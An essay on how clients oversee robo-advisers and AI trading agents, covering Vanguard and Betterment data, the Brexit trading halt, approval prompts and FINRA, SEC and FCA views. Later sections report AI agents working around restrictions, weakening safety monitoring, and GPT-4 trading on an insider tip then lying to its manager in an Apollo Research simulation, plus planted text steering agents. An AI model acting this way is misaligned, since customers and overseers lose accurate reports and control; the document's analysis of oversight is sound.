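People may start using a tool just when they have decided to change how they invest, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The study therefore compared clients who used the tool during a promotional call from the broker's human advisers with clients whom the advisers tried to call the same day but couldn't reach. The reductions in biased trading also appeared in this comparison, but the fall in volatility did not. Monthly returns relative to the market rose by 3.1 percentage points more among the clients who used the tool, a gain too large to take at face value from a sample of 542.

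The users in this comparison may still have been keener than the people who missed the call, because clients who answered but declined to use the tool are in neither group.

Clients logged in on about eleven days in the month after they first used the tool, up from ten, which suggests that automated advice makes people more watchful at first. But a study that followed clients for three years found that the extra attention wears off.

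### What Vanguard's clients look at

*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments at Vanguard before joining its Personal Advisor service between 2015 and 2017. The median client had $407,652 invested. A human adviser explained the plan before the client accepted it, and the software then traded automatically.

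The service changed these portfolios a great deal:

| Average for clients | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Wealth in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Cash and money market funds | 19% | 2% |
| Yearly fund costs | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The average Sharpe ratio rose by 16%. Risk fell by about the same percentage, while expected returns fell only slightly. Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal because clients chose when to join. Utkus also worked at Vanguard until 2020. But the changes in the portfolios follow directly from the service's algorithm, so another cause seems unlikely.

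Clients watched closely at first. In the month they joined, they logged in on about five more days than before and spent an extra 90 minutes on the website. Two months later the extra time had disappeared, although they still logged in slightly more often. By the end of the third year, they were logging in on 1.5 fewer days a month than before they joined and spending about half an hour less on the site each month. The drop in logins is large, since investors without the service logged in on 4.3 days a month on average.

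Logins through the mobile app stayed above their old level throughout. The app lets clients quickly see how much they have, but it isn't suited to detailed research. Rossi and Utkus conclude that clients first try to understand what the service is doing, then come to trust it and mostly just check their balance. Checking the balance is of little use as oversight, because clients can see from it that the market has fallen but not that the software has stopped doing something it should.

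These clients were paying partly to spend less time on their investments. Rossi and Utkus value the six hours a year saved at roughly $450, while the fee on the median portfolio would be at most $1,223. A client who kept checking the algorithm as carefully as they had once picked funds would lose that saving, which is worth over a third of the fee.

Clients could ask their adviser to change their positions. The data don't record these requests, but according to the study, "anecdotally, they do not happen often". Clients could also leave, and those who stood to gain most from the service were the least likely to. This suggests that clients respond, at least roughly, to how much the service helps them, even if they don't examine how it works.

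### What clients do when markets fall

There is much less information on how clients behave when they are frightened, and most of it comes from the firms. A Wealthfront spokeswoman told American Banker that only about a third of its clients logged in during the market correction of August 2015, and far fewer after the UK voted to leave the EU in June 2016. At Vanguard's hybrid service, calls on the day after that vote were 70% above the daily forecast.

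Wealthfront's figure may well show that its clients were calm, as the firm suggested, but it is equally consistent with clients not knowing that anything had happened. Neither firm's figure shows how many people changed a risk score or sold. The difference between the two figures makes sense because Vanguard's clients had an adviser to call, while Wealthfront's had mainly a website.

Firms also limit how often clients can intervene. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) quotes Wealthfront's rule that a client may change the risk score only once a month. The firm encouraged anyone who tried to change it more than three times in a year to find another manager. So a low rate of changes partly reflects the firm's policies.

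### Feeling in control

Firms may still have a good reason to offer settings that clients rarely use, because people are more willing to accept an algorithm they can adjust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Their next paper tested whether letting people adjust the algorithm would make them more willing to use it.

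For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a national scale of 1 to 100 in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and they knew that the model missed by 17.5 points on average. The researchers varied at random how far participants who chose the model could adjust each of its predictions. The table shows how many chose it:

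| Experiment | No changes | Up to 2 points | Up to 5 points | Up to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | 32% | not tested | not tested | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | 47% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

Many more people chose to use the model when they could make small changes to its predictions, but the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. Those who could move a prediction by up to two points moved it by only 1.3 on average.

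Online participants received 50 cents if their average error was within five points, and ten cents less for each further five points. An average error of 17.5 points therefore earned 20 cents. Someone who could move each prediction by two points, and always moved it in the right direction, would cut that error to about 15.5 points and still earn 20 cents. The control added almost nothing to participants' pay, yet the share who accepted the model rose from 47% to 68% when they had it.

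In the first round of a third experiment, all 818 participants had to use the model, but only some could adjust its predictions. Those who could change them by up to ten points were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could change nothing. When participants then chose a method for the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Being able to adjust the model at first seems to have made people more willing to use it later without adjusting it.

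Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the main result with a different forecasting task and found that it also holds for predictions made by people. In a study of about 2,000 people, the option to make five-point changes raised the share who accepted a model's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted another person's from 21% to 41%.

These experiments only tested caps of two to ten points, so a smaller cap might put people off, and predicting strangers' test scores for 50 cents is very different from investing one's savings. But D'Acunto and colleagues expect a similar effect in finance. They suggest that having to authorise each trade may make investors more willing to accept an algorithm, while also giving them room to trade too much.

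A risk slider can therefore direct the portfolio, and it can also make the client comfortable enough to sign up. The experiments show that a setting can be good at reassuring clients while barely affecting the portfolio. Suppose a robo-adviser let our client in Ohio move the share of stocks by up to two percentage points. If the recommendation were two points off the best share for this client, correcting it would be worth about 31 cents a year on $20,000, by the loss formula used earlier for standard portfolios. If it were 40 points off, the slider could only reduce the error to 38 points. The client might be just as pleased with the slider in both cases, so clients' satisfaction with their settings is poor evidence of how much the settings control.

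### How often an adviser should consult its client

In a mathematical model by Capponi and colleagues, an automated adviser is usually better off not consulting its client as often as possible, because each consultation brings noise as well as new information.

The news is about the client's life. Each month there is some chance, p, that a change such as a new job or a lost one alters how much risk the client really wants to take. The adviser learns of it only at the next consultation. With n months between consultations, the average chance that the adviser has missed a change is roughly:

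q = p(n - 1)/2

The noise comes from the market, because clients report more risk aversion than they really have after a bad spell and less after a good one. In the model, this bias depends on the average monthly surprise in the market since the last consultation. Averages vary less over longer periods, so if the bias is typically b after one month, it is typically b/√n after n months.

Suppose b is 0.23, which corresponds to one of the paper's illustrations. After a typical bad month, clients overstate their risk aversion by about 26%, so a client who should hold 52% in stocks would ask for 41%. If the adviser waited four months and the market's total shortfall was typical for that period, the client would overstate their risk aversion by 12% and ask for 46%.

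Putting the two problems together gives the average error in the adviser's picture of the client's risk tolerance:

error ≈ 0.8 × [(1 - q) × b/√n + q × √(b²/n + d²)]

Here d is the typical size of a change in the client's circumstances, and the 0.8 converts a standard deviation into an average error. The first term covers times when the adviser has missed no change and only the bias matters. The second covers times when the adviser has missed a change, so both the bias and the missed change matter.

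With the paper's figures of a 5% monthly chance of a change and d = 0.64, the average error is 18% whether the adviser consults the client monthly or yearly. The error is lowest, at 12%, when the adviser consults the client every four months. Doubling the bias lengthens the best interval from four months to seven. If clients had no bias, the adviser should consult them constantly, and if their circumstances never changed, it should consult them only at the first meeting.

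The figures are illustrations, not estimates from real clients, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that clients react to the average monthly fall. Someone who opens the app after six months and sees that $20,000 has become $16,000 may well react to the whole $4,000 loss. If clients react to the total fall since the last consultation, the bias grows with time instead of shrinking, so waiting makes both problems worse and the adviser should consult as often as it can.

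The model also groups together changes in a client's circumstances and changes in how the client feels about risk. A client who loses a job has good reason to report it that day. A feeling that stocks have become too dangerous is more likely to pass. A firm could accept changes in income or spending needs immediately and ask clients to wait a week before a change in stated risk tolerance takes effect. The general version of the model allows for this, since events in the client's life can trigger a consultation. Wealthfront's monthly limit on changes to the risk score is cruder, because the score combines answers about circumstances with answers about risk tolerance.

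Capponi and colleagues also consider whether the adviser should sometimes act against the client's wishes. Clients tend to want less in stocks during recessions, when stocks typically offer a better reward for their risk, so following those wishes lowers the Sharpe ratio. Raising the share of stocks in a recession would help in theory, but recessions are hard to identify while they are happening. They find that a cut in stocks hurts more than an equal increase helps, and suggest keeping the mix fixed throughout, which ordinary rebalancing already does.

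### Betterment's trading halt after the Brexit vote

On June 24, 2016, the morning after the UK's vote to leave the EU, Betterment placed no trades for its clients from the opening of the US market at 9:30 until about 11:45. Clients had not ordered the pause and had no setting that controlled it.

Staff at Betterment decided to halt trading after the Brexit vote. According to American Banker, they followed the markets overnight, then watched the gaps between buying and selling prices in the funds Betterment uses and waited for prices to settle. Betterment already delayed trading by half an hour every morning, and this time it extended the delay. This is a good example of oversight by the firm, because staff monitored conditions, stopped the software and restarted it when they judged it safe. In InvestmentNews's *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016),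 advisers said the halt had reminded them that there were people behind the algorithm, and one felt some relief.

Reuters reported that the stated aim was to spare clients the higher costs of trading in a volatile market. If the gap between a fund's buying and selling prices widens from 0.02% to 0.5%, a client who sells $10,000 loses half the gap, or $25 instead of $1. But if the market moves by 1% in either direction during the wait, the client gains or loses $100. For an ordinary deposit or a routine rebalancing, these gains and losses roughly cancel out over time, and the saving remains. But if a client had decided to sell that morning, the firm made them keep a risk they wanted to be rid of.

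Several competitors kept trading. The chief executive of SigFig said a firm should halt trading only when trades aren't going through properly, and that this wasn't the case. Michael Kitces, whose network of financial planners used Betterment's platform, pointed out that most of the fall came in the first 30 minutes and asked why the halt had lasted until nearly noon. He added that clients who wanted to buy at the low prices couldn't.

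Betterment emailed the outside advisers on its platform that morning but didn't tell its retail clients. Its spokesman said these clients rely on the firm to make day-to-day decisions. The client agreement let the firm suspend access without notice when markets were volatile, but the firm didn't tell American Banker how volatile they had to be. Its chief executive, Jon Stein, stood by the decision but accepted that the firm needed to communicate better, according to Finance Magnates' *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors*.

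CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) describes a disagreement among professionals about whether the halt was prudent or paternalistic. It may have been both. Even if the halt saved every client money, clients had no part in the decision and most couldn't have known about it. The following February, SEC staff suggested explaining such halts in advance, which would inform clients but still give them no say in the decision.

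Vanguard's hybrid service handled the same morning differently. Its clients had to phone an adviser before making a trade. The adviser would try to calm a worried client but would carry out the trade if the client insisted. This slows clients down but leaves the decision to them. It also costs more because the service needs staff to take the calls.

### Would clients do better with less control?

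If clients' interventions mostly lower their returns, clients might do better with a service that ignored those interventions. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Vanguard's clients got better portfolios by handing over the decisions. In the second round of the two-round forecasting experiment, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by no more than ten points were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted them freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement.

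One bad decision can also be very expensive. Suppose our client has $12,000 in stocks and $8,000 in bonds, and stocks fall by 20%. If the client sells all the stocks and buys them back only when prices have recovered, that costs $2,400, which is as much as 48 years of a typical robo-adviser's fee and more than the average loss from Betterment's coding errors. On these figures, a client who never looked at the account would come out ahead, even if they never learned of the coding error, because they would have avoided the larger loss.

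Leaving the settings alone seems like good advice for investors, and limits on how fast clients can change their risk scores probably help most of them. But this is an argument about results, and a client can get excellent results from a service they don't oversee at all, just as a passenger can have a safe flight without supervising the pilot. If clients do better when they leave the settings alone, a firm can't also cite those settings as proof that clients are in control.

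These studies also don't test what happens when the software is at fault, which is when intervention would be most useful. Vanguard's software bought the funds it was supposed to buy. The people in the experiments knew the forecasting model's average error in advance. In the model of how often to consult clients, the adviser carries out its strategy perfectly, and the client's bias is by definition a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

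Interventions also differ in risk. Asking the firm why it hasn't harvested a tax loss carries none of the risk of selling in a panic, which can cost a client thousands of dollars. A firm can make clients wait before they lower their risk score and still show them every trade, halt and change to the firm's own settings. If it hid that information because clients might react badly to a falling balance, they would also lose the chance to spot a fault.

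Someone still has to notice when results turn bad, but individual clients have little reason to do it. If a client spends six hours a year checking a $20,000 account and values that time at $72 an hour, the rate behind Rossi and Utkus' estimate, the checks cost $432, far more than the client would lose to most faults. Yet one client's question to Betterment exposed an error in more than 600 accounts. Checking can be worthwhile for clients as a group even when it isn't for any one of them, which is a good reason for the firm to do it and for regulators to make sure it does.

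## What the record implies for AI agents given limits by humans

Robo-advisers' clients seldom check their accounts closely, but the firm is still legally responsible for whether the portfolio suits them. Brokers that let AI agents trade have moved much of that responsibility to the customer. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans actions, such as placing trades, and carries them out with tools. The customer sets the agent's limits, and brokers cite those limits as proof that the customer is in control.

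### How people limit a trading agent

Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. The customer connects an agent, puts money in a separate account for it and tells it in ordinary language what to do. Robinhood (2026) suggests that someone optimistic about semiconductor companies could have an agent build a portfolio of their shares, watch for new companies and rebalance regularly.

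In September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, according to Robinhood, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents. That is a small share of its 27.7 million customers. The Information reported in July that most customers using agents were experimenting, and that some of them were using agents more for research than for trading.

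People limit these agents in four main ways:

| Limit | Example | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A separate account, or a monthly cap on a card | The broker's or bank's software |
| Permitted actions | Buying and selling stocks, but no short sales | The tools the broker gives the agent |
| Approval | The customer confirms each trade | A setting in the app, or the agent's own habit of asking |
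| Instructions | "Keep the risk low and don't trade too much" | The agent's interpretation |

Approval appears twice in the last column because it has worked in two ways. For customers' own agents, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warned that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had told it not to ask. The built-in agents ask for approval of each trade by default. Customers can switch this off, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that they still bear the losses from a bad trade if they do. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would turn a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock.

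Since June 2026, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments within limits the user sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Schwab is more cautious in its pilot, which lets traders connect one AI model but bars that model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

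Payments companies are working on a more formal kind of limit. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user gives an agent a mandate, a cryptographically signed digital document. If the user is present for the purchase, the mandate they sign covers the exact basket and price. Otherwise, they sign one in advance that sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A shop or bank can check that the user agreed to those terms and that nobody has altered them since.

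A signed mandate would help in disputes. For a time, Betterment had no accurate record of which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting, and signed mandates would have provided one. But a signature proves only what the user agreed to. If the mandate is for "a reliable laptop under $800", software can check the price, but someone still has to judge whether the laptop is reliable.

### A $500 cap on each trade

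Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 and caps each trade at $500. This looks careful, since no order can involve more than 5% of the money. But the daily cost of trading is:

cost = n × v × c

Here n is the number of trades, v is the value of each, and c is the cost as a share of that value. Many brokers charge no commission, so c comes mostly from the gap between buying and selling prices. If the agent makes 100 trades of $500 in a day at a cost of 0.2%, the customer loses 100 × $500 × 0.002 = $100, or 1% of the account, even though every trade is within its limit. After 20 trading days the customer would have lost $2,000 even if prices had not moved. The cap would not interrupt this trading, though some brokers' rules on frequent trading would.

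The customer has limited v and left n and c free. To keep annual trading costs to no more than 1% of the original $10,000, they would need to limit the total value traded to $100 / 0.002, or $50,000 a year, which is the amount the agent in the example trades every day.

The $500 cap on each purchase doesn't limit risk either. With 20 purchases, the agent could put the whole $10,000 account into one company, and a 30% fall in its shares would then cost $3,000. Preventing that requires a limit on how much of the account can be in any one holding.

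A limit on losses covers more kinds of failure because it applies to the result. If the broker stopped the agent once the account had lost 5%, the heavy trading would end after five days and a $500 loss. The same limit would stop an agent holding a sensible stock portfolio in many ordinary market falls, so a customer might well raise it after a few false alarms and forget to lower it again. Citigroup did much the same with its price control in 2020.

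None of these limits is hard to set once someone has thought of it. At a robo-adviser, investment staff and engineers have already decided how much one asset class can grow and when the software may trade. A customer using an AI agent has to anticipate the need for such limits alone, or rely on the agent's judgement.

That judgement matters even for the cap. If the customer asks for $2,000 of a fund, the agent could stay within the cap by placing four orders of $500. The customer may have only wanted to avoid large single orders, in which case this is fine, or they may have wanted nothing big to happen without their knowledge. Rule-based software would do whatever its engineers had decided, but an agent has to guess what the customer meant or ask.

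Agents sometimes guess that an action is allowed when it would let them finish the task. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. OpenAI reported the same month that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### What FINRA, the SEC and the FCA say about agents

Greg Ruppert, chief regulatory operations officer at FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". The four orders are within the agent's actual authority but may be beyond what the customer intended. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert also warns of agents that act without human approval and chains of reasoning that make an outcome hard to trace.

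FINRA published his observations on January 27, 2026, according to Orrick. They create no new requirements and concern agents that brokers use themselves. FINRA holds that its existing rules are technology-neutral, so a firm has the same duties whether a person or a program does the work. For generative AI, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) reports that FINRA suggests firms log prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors.

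A broker's obligations to a customer who brings their own agent are less clear. Robinhood said in its May disclosures that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress writing with five colleagues, asked the SEC in June whether using such an agent reduces any of the broker's obligations. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on order size, approval procedures or transaction logs.

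The registration question matters most for oversight. A robo-adviser owes its client a fiduciary duty, so someone is responsible for whether the portfolio is suitable. If the broker only executes orders and the developer only supplies a general-purpose model, perhaps nobody has that duty, and the customer's limits have to take the place of suitability rules.

The SEC's public statements have been brief. Brian Daly, who directs its investment management division, said in January that AI able to carry out its own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was talking about how advisers vote clients' shares, so this is only weak guidance on trading. In October the SEC (2026) included "super intelligence" among its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Hunter (2026), in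 *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that an executive order in September told federal agencies to use this term for AI. She adds, citing the law firm MoFo, that the SEC's emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their AI towards how they protect themselves from criminals who use it. That is a useful priority, but claims about human control seem to deserve as much attention as before.

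In the UK, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI might change retail finance. When the FCA announced the result, it predicted that AI will "execute decisions within agreed parameters", which is almost exactly how the FCA has long defined discretionary management.

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles a person can have, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The observer no longer makes each decision but has two tasks, "setting parameters and overseeing outcomes afterwards". Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to look at, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. He expects firms to require approval for actions that are valuable or hard to reverse, and to automate more of the routine ones.

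Mills is a little generous when he writes that a consumer whose agent switches their insurance within set limits "may still be in control". By his own account, the agent has taken over the work of understanding and comparing the policies, and without doing that work the consumer can't easily tell whether the switch was a good one.

The FCA will decide which of the review's recommendations to adopt. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects no change to the Consumer Duty or to the regime that holds named senior managers accountable. It also expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026, and to review which AI services fall under its rules. Clearer guidance could already help many people. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the review, only about two in five correctly identified how much protection they have when they use tools like ChatGPT for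 financial advice.

### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Customers can supervise agents themselves only if they can recognise bad advice. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, in which 64 people discussed possible investments with advisers built on a language model. Personalised advice helped people make better decisions than general advice did when the adviser had identified their preferences correctly, but it could steer them towards unsuitable investments when the adviser had got them wrong.

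In a study by Takayanagi and colleagues, participants rated the advisers favourably but couldn't consistently tell good ones from bad. They preferred an adviser with an extroverted manner to a conscientious one, though the extroverted one gave worse advice. The researchers conclude that inexpert users have "no safety net" if the model makes a mistake.

The model in this experiment is well out of date, and a current one would make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the people better judges. Rarer mistakes could be harder to catch, because people pay less attention to a system that usually works.

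Approval prompts have a similar problem. The best figures come from programming, where developers have used agents longer. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests.

A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether users are reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the user refuses 70. A careful user might have refused all 20 harmful requests and 50 others that they simply didn't want. A user who refused at random would have stopped only one or two of the harmful ones. Both users would have the same approval rate. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant some harmful requests.

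Anthropic had also found, a month earlier, that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work, which can be good oversight.

Expecting the same from investors would be optimistic. Programmers can read the code an agent writes, run it and usually undo it, whereas a customer can undo a trade only by trading back at the current price. Many customers would also struggle to say what was wrong with the trade.

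Checking every trade also takes time. If the agent with the $500 cap asked for approval 100 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to check, the customer would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals. Most people would soon switch approvals off or stop reading the requests.

Approval prompts make people more comfortable. In the survey for the Mills Review, 30% of adults said they would definitely or probably use AI that acted on their finances but asked permission each time, compared with 20% for AI that acted alone within preset goals. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it slightly. Firms therefore have a reason to offer approval prompts whether or not anyone reads them.

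### The four tests applied to a trading agent

The limits a broker enforces are fairly reliable but cover only a few things. A customer's written instructions can cover almost anything, but they work only if the agent follows them.

A separate account limits the customer's losses to the amount deposited if the agent can only buy stocks with the customer's own cash. Someone who tries out an agent this way with $200 hardly needs any other protection. But Robinhood also plans to let agents trade options and futures, and some of those trades can lose more than the original stake.

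Customers can tell an agent much more in ordinary language than they can with a risk slider. They can say that they need $6,000 for a house deposit in March, or that they already own too much of their employer's stock. Few robo-advisers' questionnaires would pick up the excess stock.

But an agent may not follow an instruction it has understood. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the language model GPT-4 managed a stock portfolio under pressure to make a profit. The researchers told it that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave it an inside tip. It often traded on the tip and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often today's agents would do this. But it shows why a customer shouldn't rely only on an agent's own account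 of what it did.

An instruction's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. If a developer updates the model, "low risk" might come to mean 30% in stocks instead of 45%. Something similar happened with Betterment's tax-loss harvesting. This is a good reason to record the model's version, as FINRA suggests.

Robinhood's customers can see trades more easily than customers of most robo-advisers can, because Robinhood notifies them of every trade and shows a live list of activity. A customer who gets 100 notifications in a day knows that something odd is happening, even without reading them. But notifications can't reveal a trade that the agent should have made and didn't. If the agent failed to sell a stock that the customer had told it to sell below $40, the customer would see nothing, just like the Betterment clients whose harvesting was off.

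Customers also see much less of what leads up to a trade. Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each customer with an agent account. Most of these uses are presumably price checks and other harmless requests, but nobody will read 200 a day to find the one where the agent misread a figure.

Robinhood's customers have real power to correct an agent because they can disconnect it with a tap, which is quicker than closing an account at a robo-adviser. But disconnecting doesn't reverse earlier trades, and the customer has to be awake and worried enough to do it. Robinhood promises that customers keep oversight of their agents "24/7", yet it warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". The warning is probably more accurate for anyone whose job keeps them from watching an agent all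 day.

Firms' incentives matter with AI agents too. Robinhood earns money when customers trade, so it gains little by encouraging them to cap the number of trades. There is no evidence that it has designed its agents to trade more than they should. But Schwab's cash constraint shows why it matters who chose the defaults, and most customers won't think of a limit that their broker doesn't offer.

### Where the comparison with robo-advisers breaks down

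Agents are harder to oversee in some ways. Auditors can test every answer to a questionnaire, but they can't test every sentence a customer might type to an agent, and the same sentence may produce different trades on different days. Unlike a rule that rebalances at five percentage points, agents also read news, company reports and social media, where someone could plant text to influence them. Foster and Sherman raise this risk in their letter.

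Agents can also do more than a rebalancing rule can. A faulty rule can put the client in the wrong mix of a dozen funds, but a faulty agent with access to thousands of stocks, and later perhaps options and cryptocurrency, can fail in ways the client never considered when setting the limits.

Other differences favour agents. An agent can ask follow-up questions that questionnaires leave out, and point out conflicting instructions before it buys anything. It can respond the same day if the customer mentions losing their job. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking standard, a good agent could be under better human control than a fixed rule, because it can respond to reasons that no setting covers.

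An agent can also explain each trade. The explanation may not give the real reason, but a customer who reads "I bought this because you said you wanted income" can at least correct a misunderstanding. Because the agent works through a broker's tools, the broker can log every request and order. Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

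Logs, like Two Sigma's automatic tickets, do little good if nobody reviews them. But software could read agents' logs much more cheaply than people can. A second model could compare every trade with the customer's instructions and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Mills notes that developers already combine agents that check each other's work. Two copies of the same model might miss the same errors, so a firm would have to test the second model as well.

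Whether agents are easier or harder to oversee than robo-advisers depends a good deal on the controls firms build around them. A broker that gives customers only an agent, a cap and an off switch makes little use of agents' advantages for oversight. Brokers could offer better oversight than most robo-advisers do now if they made the agent ask about unclear instructions, enforced limits on turnover and concentration, and had staff follow up on doubtful trades.

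### What a firm should have to show before claiming a human in the loop

A firm that claims to have a human in the loop should have to show how often a person can actually approve or stop the agent's actions. If customers have switched off approvals for 60% of trades, the firm can make the claim for at most the other 40%. It should publish the share of trades that need approval by value as well as by number, since people may approve many small trades and let the large ones run without approval.

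Where customers do approve trades, the firm should show that they can recognise a bad one. With customers' consent to occasional tests, it could plant orders that clearly break their instructions, and cancel any approved ones before they reach the market. If customers were sent 29 planted orders and refused them all, the firm could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such orders, because people who caught fewer would get 29 right in a row less than 5% of the time. The planted orders would need to resemble the mistakes agents really make. A firm with 150,000 customers could run thousands of these tests and report how long people looked at each order before deciding.

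The firm should also be able to show that:

- its own software enforces the numerical limits, including when an agent splits an order or trades many times a day;
- the off switch works, with figures for how many seconds pass before the last order and what happens to orders already waiting;
- it keeps the customer's instructions, the agent's orders and the model's version together, and a named person reviews a sample of them;
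- it tests the agent again whenever the model or its tools change, and tells customers if their instructions will have a different effect.

Meeting these demands would cost money, and applying all of them to someone experimenting with $200 would be excessive. A firm can avoid most of them by claiming less. It can tell customers that they have set a maximum loss, that the agent will trade without asking them, and that nobody at the firm is watching.
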